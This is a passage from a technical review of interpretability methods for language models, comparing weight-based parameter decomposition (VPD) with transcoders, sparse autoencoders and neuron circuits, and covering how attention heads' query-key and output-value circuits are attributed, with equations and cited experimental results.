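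The larger set is more robust but still incomplete. It also raises the probability of "her" to nearly 1, from somewhat above one half in the original model. This overconfidence isn't surprising, because the search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than agreement with all of the original model's predictions.

Removing individual subcomponents gives more direct evidence about their roles. After "<u,v", the original model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent in the layer-3 MLP lowers this to 0.158, and removing one in the layer-2 MLP lowers it to 0.243. After either removal, the model favours other punctuation, which suggests that both subcomponents help it choose the right kind of bracket. Removing both lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046.

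Removing the two subcomponents separately lowers the log-odds of the prediction, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.86 and 1.32. If these effects added up, removing both would leave a probability of about 0.047, almost exactly what Bushnaq and colleagues measured. If the layer-2 subcomponent worked mainly through the layer-3 one, removing both should have lowered the probability less than that. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the two work partly in series, and their attribution graph does contain a path from one to the other, but the ablations on this prompt fit two mostly parallel contributions better.

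### Editing the emoticon prediction by hand

A more ambitious test is to rewrite a mechanism and predict the new behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" would be followed by "o". The edit has to depend on how the model interprets the colon in context, because most colons have nothing to do with emoticons.

They found six subcomponents in the second matrix of the layer-2 MLP that were active on the first character of emoticons and had little or no activation elsewhere. They edited one of them, $u_cv_c^\top$. They kept its reading direction $v_c$ and replaced its writing direction $u_c$ with $\hat o$, the direction of length 1 that promotes the token "o":

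$$W'=W-(u_c+\alpha\,\hat o)\,v_c^\top$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The formula has a minus sign because this subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons. For example, if the activation is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edited matrix writes 6 units in the direction of "o". Where the activation is close to zero, the edit should change almost nothing.

The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended, but it also changed other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured these side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on text where the subcomponent was not in use. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank correction to a weight matrix. A correction trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near emoticons, but not on the other text. One trained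 on 947 examples had smaller side effects on both. Some of the side effects may come from layer 3, which also uses the edited subcomponent's output.

This is evidence that the subcomponent's reading direction picks out emoticons. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the account, because the edit discards the original writing direction and so doesn't test what that direction did. Bushnaq and colleagues measured success only where this subcomponent was active, so the results don't show how many emoticons it missed. They acknowledge that they chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed to handle it almost exclusively.

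They didn't compare the edit with steering by SAE features, and no other study seems to have done so on this task. An SAE feature that is active on the same characters could trigger the same increase in the probability of "o", although the SAE would have to run alongside the model, whereas the hand edit is stored in the weights. If both methods raised the probability equally, the one with fewer side effects would have the more precise emoticon detector. The edit shows that people can use a weight-based account to change a model, but without this comparison it doesn't show that the account captures something an SAE would miss.

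## Correspondence tests: whether learned units match parts of the model

A dictionary is a trained network, so its features depend on its size, training objective and random starting point as well as on the model. Researchers can test how much comes from the model by checking whether the features match parts that exist without any dictionary, most obviously MLP neurons. Work from 2026 suggests that neurons describe some computations about as well as learned features do, although most researchers had given up on them because single neurons are hard to interpret.

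### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Some sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs.

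Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb, measured as the difference between the scores of the two forms. To test a circuit $C$ made of neurons, Arora and colleagues set all other neurons to their average values and calculated

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the preference of the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every neuron has its average value. If these are 4 and 0, a circuit with a preference of 3.6 has a score of 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit, after which the preference should disappear.

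Earlier comparisons with SAEs had treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the hidden layer instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinearity, which acts on each hidden neuron separately and so makes the model more likely to use individual neurons as units. The output coordinates have no such nonlinearity, and one neuron in this model can write to all 4,096 of them, so keeping its contribution may mean keeping thousands of coordinates.

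The rest of the improvement came from a better way of choosing neurons. A common method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between one input's activations and another's. Its estimates can be noisy in deep models. The alternative, RelP, needs only one gradient calculation. Like the local replacement model behind an attribution graph, it holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators constant, and it does the same with part of the MLP's nonlinearity. The score of a neuron $v$ is then

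$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $x'$ is the same sentence with the other grammatical number.

RelP also has a rule for products. A neuron in Llama has the value $a=s\,g\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two readings of the stream and $s$ is a factor that RelP holds constant. Multiplying each reading by its gradient would credit $g$ and $u$ with $a$ each, for a total of $2a$. RelP halves both credits so they add up to $a$.

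With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, out of about 459,000 neurons at each token. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller, even though they could include the SAE's error terms, which should have helped. The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to score above 0.8, which is far more than anyone could read.

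Agreement is also an easy case, because it depends on a single distinction. The state-capital question is harder. For the Dallas example, RelP selected 257 neurons in the chat version of the same Llama model. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling any group except the one for the word "state" changed the most likely answer. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

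These neurons fit their groups only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the neurons for saying "Austin" promotes words ending in "un". Selecting neurons by hand also makes the account look tidier than the full set of 257 would. Still, researchers found the two-step structure without training a dictionary, so a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) isn't needed to find it. Ameisen and colleagues had compared CLTs only with neurons chosen by the size of their activations, a weaker baseline than neurons chosen by their effect.

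### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons already work this well, a transcoder may have learned many of them. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* on models whose MLPs, like Llama's, multiply two readings of the stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}x\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. For one neuron, let $g=w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u=w_{\mathrm{up}}\cdot x$. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)\approx g$ and the neuron's value is about $gu$, with gradient

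$$u\,w_{\mathrm{gate}}+g\,w_{\mathrm{up}}$$

The gradient points along $w_{\mathrm{up}}+w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ when $g$ and $u$ are about equal, and along $w_{\mathrm{up}}-w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ when $u\approx-g$. A strongly active neuron therefore reads one direction when its value is positive and another when it is negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two units.

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder matches a neuron's reading direction and its decoder matches the same neuron's writing direction, each with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches are very unlikely to arise by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, the closest of 20,480 random directions to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09.

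Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active far more often than other features. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they made up 5.9% of a transcoder's features and 58% of its activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the shares were 37% and 83%. Whether they account for over half of late-layer activations depends on the layer and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, their share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model, ranged from 14% to 59% across 13 publicly available transcoders and was more than half in seven.

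Single-layer dictionaries also find neurons, so finding these units doesn't require the MLP's input as well as its output. In an SAE that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on one MLP's output, features matching a neuron's writing direction made up 4% of the dictionary and 19% of activations.

A further test compares each transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. Olah proposed penalizing the mismatch during training, but this test only measures it. A transcoder's Jacobian, like a ReLU layer's, is a sum with one term for each active unit, so each feature's contribution can be separated. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. It was the same with only the neuron features kept, and about 0.05 with only the other features kept. In late layers, an equal number of the model's own neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the whole transcoder.

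The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies an important neuron is bound to do fairly well. A feature that correctly described a computation spread over many neurons should also improve the match, but most of the other features barely do. The measure covers only small changes to the input. Even the best transcoders are far from a perfect match.

Neurons can also replace MLPs, though not without help. If an MLP keeps only its few dozen most active neurons, its output is inaccurate, and in Gemma 3 4B the error is larger than that from guessing the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore trained a linear correction for each layer:

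$$\hat y=W_{\mathrm{recon}}\,y+b$$

where $y$ is the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the KL divergence from the original model fell below that of transcoders, while the reconstruction error stayed higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the neurons. The correction for Gemma 3 4B has about 6.6 million weights per layer, which apply to every token and don't count towards sparsity. Its training also rewarded a low KL divergence, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct each MLP's output. Part of the difference may come from the training goal, as in the comparison between VPD and transcoders.

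### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Transcoder features do much better than neurons on specific concepts. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the unit that best separated texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons.

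The neurons still carry the information, since a classifier that used eight of them could detect the pairs almost perfectly. The model does not have a separate neuron for each pair, and this is expected if early layers rely heavily on superposition. Neuron features are also rare in early layers.

The share of pairs that have their own feature also depends on how the transcoder was trained. Two transcoders for the same model, Qwen 3 4B, detected the pairs about equally well, but a standard one passed the test for only 2.6% of pairs, while the other passed for 21.7%. The second one's training required smaller subsets of its features to reconstruct the output by themselves.

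Weak activations are another problem for neurons. In one test, a language model was given ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to identify which of the two units another excerpt activated. The model did about equally well on neurons and transcoder features when all the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations. When the excerpts covered the full range of activations, it did noticeably worse on neurons. A neuron may therefore have a clear meaning at its strongest activations and several meanings at weaker ones.

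A transcoder can sometimes separate meanings that are mixed within individual neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings are active in layer 22. The transcoder combines two to four neurons at a time into features that respond specifically to red. This result comes from only one prompt, but it is the kind that originally motivated dictionaries.

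Features that match neurons poorly may matter even when they seem to do nothing alone. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a public dictionary that write to the same directions as these neurons. Of these features, 63 closely match the neurons' writing directions. The table gives the model's accuracy at addition after they removed each group.

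| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The 24 weakly matched features | No noticeable change |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |

They regard the 24 features as artifacts of incomplete training. The last row suggests otherwise, because removing the 24 along with the 63 causes a further drop of 45 percentage points. The 24 seem to carry part of the same signal as the 63, and the model seems able to do without them only while the other features are intact.

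### Agreement between training runs

A feature that reflects the model should reappear when someone retrains the dictionary from a different starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder both had a similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run. The first three rows of the table use TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active.

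| Transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| TopK, 256,000 features | 20,400 | 14,200 |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 11,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | 13,000 |

In the smallest transcoder, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features were neuron features. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of recurring features. This supports the view that most of the features these transcoders reliably learn are neuron features.

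The JumpReLU transcoder is strong evidence against extending that view to all transcoders. At least 54,000 of its recurring features don't match a neuron, and nobody has explained what they represent. JumpReLU isn't an unusual design, since the Gemma transcoders with the highest shares of neuron features also use it.

A feature's starting point can matter because training may barely move it. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoders of neuron features had turned almost completely away from their random starting directions, but the other encoders still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead, the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Very different encoders can therefore do equally well on the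 training objective. In the JumpReLU transcoder, by contrast, most active features moved far from their starting points.

SAE features that fail to recur across training runs may still reflect structure in the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing the unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. But the unstable features of different runs occupied largely the same subspace, so SAEs from different runs can represent the same subspace with different features.

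Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often represented phrases and broader meanings. This difference in content partly contradicts the idea that instability comes only from the choice of axes.

### Feature splitting and interpretability in VPD

As a dictionary grows, it often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. This feature splitting makes the number of features depend on the size of the dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD should avoid it because the masks would leave many of the narrow subcomponents partly on, and these would interfere with the one in use. They argue that VPD rejects a lookup table of training texts for the same reason.

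To test this, they ran VPD on their four-layer model with between half and four times as many subcomponents as in the main decomposition (roughly 19,000 to 156,000). The number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. By contrast, the number of live features in per-layer and cross-layer transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

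They also compared writing directions between small and large versions. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of features had more than one match in a version with 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7%. This is weaker evidence against splitting than it appears, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run. The steady count is better evidence, although it doesn't mean that each run finds the same subcomponents.

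In fact, VPD does worse than ordinary transcoders when researchers repeat the training. Bushnaq and colleagues found the best match for each unit in a second run and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Units | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
| CLT, trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
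| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| CLT, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |

For whole subcomponents, which combine a reading and a writing direction, the similarity was only 0.28. Much of that drop is expected, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their parts, and $0.52\times0.48\approx0.25$. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the similarity only to 0.32, so the disagreement isn't just about how to divide a component into rank-one pieces.

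VPD's units are about as readable as those of ordinary transcoders. In a test called intruder detection, a language model sees several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's scores were competitive with those of transcoders trained on MLP outputs, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output. These scores exclude causal importances below 0.1, and VPD scored much worse when they were included. The cut-off seems fair, because the model predicts text almost equally well without those weakly important subcomponents.

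### Why the tests disagree

High agreement between runs can come from the training objective. For the same kind of transcoder, agreement dropped from 0.81 to 0.44 when the training target changed from each MLP's output to the final output. Reconstructing every MLP output, including any useless interference, constrains the features more tightly than matching the final output does. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case runs shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly. That possibility weakens any claim that one particular run has found the model's mechanisms.

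Readability is even weaker evidence that a unit matches part of the model, as the earlier experiments on random networks suggested. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) restricted the SAE instead of randomising the model. Some versions froze the encoder or decoder at random values, and another kept each feature close to its random starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

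These SAEs were only partly random. A feature that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still gain a perpendicular part 0.6 times its length, and the unfrozen parts can adapt to the model. Even so, the result means that intruder scores for VPD or a transcoder can't establish that the units belong to the model. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap in artificial data with 3,200 known features that occur at very unequal frequencies. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

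Comparing features with neurons avoids some of these problems but assumes that the model's units are single neurons. In Olah's absolute-value layer, the real neurons each handle one coordinate, while the memorising feature reads and writes $p=(1,1,1)$. Its cosine similarity with each neuron is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$, so it correctly, but narrowly, fails the 0.6 threshold. It would probably pass the other two tests, because training on the repeated data would favour it in every run and it has an obvious meaning. But a feature that correctly combined three neurons in equal parts, as some of the features for "red" may do, would also have a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would fail too.

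The same ambiguity affects cross-layer transcoders. In the two that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They see this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly captured a computation spread over several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either. Deciding between these explanations requires changing the neurons separately in the original model.

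## Case studies of attention layers

Transcoders replace only MLPs, and most of the tests so far concern MLPs too. But a language model's attention layers determine which earlier words matter for predicting the next one, and on some prompts that is most of the computation.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at the current token and $x_j$ the stream at an earlier one. Leaving aside normalisation, a constant scale and information about position, an attention head gives the earlier token the score

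$$s_{ij}=x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j$$

The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are proportional to $e^{s_{ij}}$ and add up to 1. The head then adds to the current token's stream

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

The four matrices therefore affect the head's output only through two products. The query-key (QK) circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to. The output-value (OV) circuit, $W_OW_V$, determines what it copies from those positions.

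In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah describes some standard heads in terms of features. The OV circuit of a copying head turns a feature for X into a feature for saying X. The OV circuit of a previous-token head turns a feature for X into a feature for "the previous token was X". An induction head, which continues a pattern that has occurred before, uses both previous-token information and copying. If the current token is X, its QK circuit makes the head attend to a token that came after an earlier X, and its OV circuit copies that token.

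### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as constants, so it includes the OV circuits but not the QK circuits. Ameisen and colleagues give two examples of what this leaves out. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects features for "Sally" on the earlier token directly to the output. This shows that the model produced "Sally" because the name had occurred before, but not why it produced that word rather than another. Older work on induction heads could explain this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might even be a step backwards.

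The other example is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but omits the interesting step of how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to find the features for correct answers by hand. They report many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

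Freezing is still common. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses it for language models. Mazur and colleagues use it for their diffusion model and leave explaining attention patterns to future work.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the missing half. Suppose a dictionary writes the current token's stream as a sum of features $f_p$ with activations $a_p$, and the earlier token's stream as a sum of features $f_r$ with activations $b_r$. Multiplying out the score gives one term for each pair:

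$$s_{ij}\approx\sum_{p,r}a_p\,b_r\;f_p^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_r$$

Suppose the current token has two features, with activations 2 and 1, and the earlier token has one, with activation 3. If the QK circuit connects the two feature pairs with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6, for a score of 2.4. Further terms cover the dictionary's bias and errors.

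The method also calculates how much each head contributes to an edge in the graph. This is hard with transcoders, because an edge that spans many layers can pass through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore used SAEs on the residual stream of every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that edges through MLPs again depend on gradients, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

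Surprisingly, single-layer SAEs were good enough for this. The frozen graphs had the features for the "Aunt Sally" prompt but lacked the weights that connect features on one token to features on another.

On that prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these heads read on the "Sally" token, the model began to predict generic names for aunts. This effect required removing the feature in 3–10% of all heads. Less than half as many were needed when the attention of the remaining heads was frozen, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for the removal.

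In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to correct-answer features, and did so more strongly when the context required answering a multiple-choice question. Experiments that weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C supported this account. How the model computes these features is still partly unknown because error terms hide the inputs from other tokens.

The method also unexpectedly revealed that, when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't. The model doesn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Because the intervention affects only the QK circuit, it is good evidence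 that where these heads attend determines the answer.

A list of feature pairs doesn't fully explain an attention pattern, because the attention a token gets depends on how its score compares with the scores of other tokens. If one pair of features adds 5 to the score of every earlier token, it will top the list for each of them but have no effect on the attention weights. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of the other tokens, but they have no automatic way to find which comparisons matter.

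### What the same heads do on other text

A mechanism found on one prompt may be only a small part of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined one of the heads that select the answer in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated the head most contained such a question. In the examples they studied, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant, such as the sentiment in a classification task, and copied it.

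The features for these different kinds of relevance are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar directions. A dictionary for the stream would list them as unrelated, and only the weights show that this head treats them alike. Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that one layer's activations cannot supply this kind of information.

Another head reverses the relationship between a country and its cities. In the residual stream, their vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for cities elsewhere. The country's name should therefore attend more to foreign cities than to its own. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them didn't. In 98% of these sentences,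 the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, so this is probably only part of the head's function.

Explanations of single examples also miss general limits. One head links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. The feature pairs suggested that it would work for every year from 1000 to 1999, but it attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

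### Query and key subcomponents that cross heads

Both studies start from individual heads, but a model might spread one operation over several. VPD doesn't assume that heads are the right units. It stacks the query matrices of all the heads in a layer into one matrix and decomposes that, and does the same for the keys. Each subcomponent $u_cv_c^\top$ has one reading direction $v_c$, while its writing direction $u_c$ has a separate section $u_c^{(n)}$ for each head $n$. The score in that head becomes a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

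$$s_{ij}^{(n)}=\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot x_i)\,\Big(u_c^{(n)\top}R_\tau\,u_{c'}^{(n)}\Big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_j)$$

The rotation $R_\tau$ depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens, because this model encodes position by rotating its queries and keys. The middle factor doesn't depend on the text, so Bushnaq and colleagues could plot it for every pair, head and distance. In layer 1 of their four-layer model, the live query and key subcomponents make only 720 pairs. A dictionary with millions of features has far too many pairs to plot this way.

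Most of these subcomponents have weights in all six heads of the layer. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence that the heads share a computation, and there are good reasons for caution. A query subcomponent may write to a head in which no key responds to it. The format also favours spreading. Suppose one head's query matrix contains $p\,v^\top$ and another's contains $q\,v^\top$. Stacked, they form

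$$\begin{pmatrix}p\\q\end{pmatrix}v^\top$$

This has rank one, so VPD can store it as a single subcomponent. If the model always needs both parts at once, one subcomponent is penalized less than two, even if the heads use the parts for unrelated purposes.

### Previous-token behaviour

The best-tested case is attention to the previous token. In layer 1, head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on that token, and several other heads also attend to it substantially. The largest query subcomponent, number 316, is important on 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key subcomponent, number 329, is important on 99.8%.

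When two subcomponents are nearly always active, their interaction can't depend on which words are present, but it can depend on the distance between tokens. In a simplified example with two coordinates that rotate by one radian per token, the interaction might be $\cos(\tau-1)$, where $\tau$ is the number of tokens back. This equals 0.54 for the current token, 1 for the previous one, 0.54 for the one before that and −0.42 for the next. A real head sums the contributions of 64 such pairs of coordinates, which can rotate at different speeds. The measured interaction between subcomponents 316 and 329 was strongest at short distances and weak or negative at long ones, in head 1 and in other heads.

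Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the query subcomponents one at a time. Removing subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made almost no difference to average attention. In a separate calculation, subtracting only the term for the pair 316 and 329 from the scores also destroyed attention to recent tokens across heads.

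The agreement across heads is convincing. The contrast with other query subcomponents is less convincing, because a subcomponent that matters on only a few tokens would barely change an average over all tokens, whatever its role. Subcomponent 316 also has other functions. With a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation, brackets and newlines, it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, and some heads attend to boundaries further back than others do. Removing subcomponent 316 disrupts both behaviours, so the subtraction is better evidence for this particular pair.

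Even if the heads share a rule for where to attend, they might copy different information. Each head's OV circuit can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads read, giving more weight to directions in which the data varies. These subspaces overlapped about as much as expected by chance or slightly less, while the subspaces the heads write to overlapped about as much as expected by chance or slightly more. This weakly suggests that several heads attend to the same token to copy different information from it, which would let the layer move more information than one head could.

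One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with key subcomponents for "it" and "there" to detect phrases like "there is", mainly in head 3 and to a lesser extent in head 5. The query subcomponent is also strongly active on the verb in "she is", but it usually isn't important there because no matching key is present. The detector sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

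These attention measurements don't show what the model does with the information, but the earlier example of closing the bracket in "<u,v" gives some evidence. In layer 1, subcomponent 316 directs attention back to "<" through both the previous-token key and the boundary key. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the relevant output subcomponents of layer 1 at the last token, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing those of layer 2 lowered it to 0.02 and raised the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so layer 2 seems to help the model tell which kind of bracket is open. The attribution graph suggests that layer 1's output also helps form layer 2's query.

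### How clear the advantage is

VPD has a practical advantage: pairs of its subcomponents explain where a head attends without a dictionary of features. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that theirs may be the first satisfying decomposition of attention computations that can involve several heads.

That depends on whether models contain computations that can't be understood head by head. Heads do seem to share work. In one example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), it took more than 40 heads to account for 80% of the attributions in ordinary GPT-2, but only five in a version trained to have sparse attention. But heads that contribute to the same result can still each be understandable alone. In the same week that the VPD paper appeared, Luger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that emerges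 only when several heads are viewed together. Previous-token attention isn't such a case, since it is visible in individual heads.

Methods trained on activations can also find computations that span several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time, and reports that they are especially good at revealing features computed by several original heads. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, researchers at Fudan University have added these small heads to attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, along with the feature pairs that explain where each one attends. Qwen3-1.7B is about 25 times the size of the model VPD decomposed.

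Rank may become a problem for weight-based methods in larger models. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of rank-one heads cannot approximate every real head well, and that the answer-selection head may do a single job that needs many dimensions. VPD could still represent such a head exactly as a sum of pairs, but the sum might have too many terms to read, and this is hard to test in a four-layer model. Nobody has yet compared VPD with feature-pair attribution on the same heads, although researchers have recovered a known circuit for indirect objects from the weights of a larger pretrained model. For now, the benefit of adding weights to a single-layer dictionary is clearest in attention, but Kamath and colleagues got much of that benefit by combining ordinary SAEs with the model's own query and key matrices.

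## Parameter decomposition in larger pretrained models

VPD's main experiment used a model with 67 million weights, and the compute required grows quickly with model size. Multiplying an activation by a matrix with $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ outputs takes about $2d_{\mathrm{in}}d_{\mathrm{out}}$ operations per token, while passing it through $C$ rank-one subcomponents takes about $2C(d_{\mathrm{in}}+d_{\mathrm{out}})$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, 3,072 subcomponents take five times as many operations as the matrix itself. According to Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, each training step also runs the original model once, trains the network that predicts the importances, and runs the decomposed model forwards and backwards for every reconstruction loss and every step of the search for damaging masks. They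 expect that decomposing the largest current models will require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known answer to guide the choice of settings.

Deeper models are also harder to decompose because VPD's reconstruction losses compare only final outputs. An error in an early matrix passes through all the later layers, which may cancel it or mix its effect with those of other errors, so the losses show only indirectly what to correct. A local signal, which compares the matrix's output with that of its replacement, avoids this problem.

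In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied VPD to one MLP matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, training it either on the model's final output or on the matrix's own output. With the final output, VPD never came close enough to the original model's loss for a fair comparison with other methods, even after 1.6 billion tokens. With the matrix's own output, it raised the loss by only 0.0009 after 4.2 million tokens. But the second version also left out the random and worst-case masks, so part of the improvement may come from an easier task. It also has to reproduce parts of the matrix's output that later layers ignore.

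### Decomposing only what some inputs use

Targeted decomposition, published in July 2026, keeps VPD's strict requirements but applies them to a chosen set of inputs, as Bushnaq and colleagues had suggested. Simply running VPD on those inputs isn't enough. Their activations may lie along only a few directions, in which case training leaves the subcomponents arbitrary in all other directions, and removing one has unpredictable effects on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on the target inputs and on ordinary text together. They write each matrix as

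$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top+m_\Delta\Big(W-\sum_c u_cv_c^\top\Big)$$

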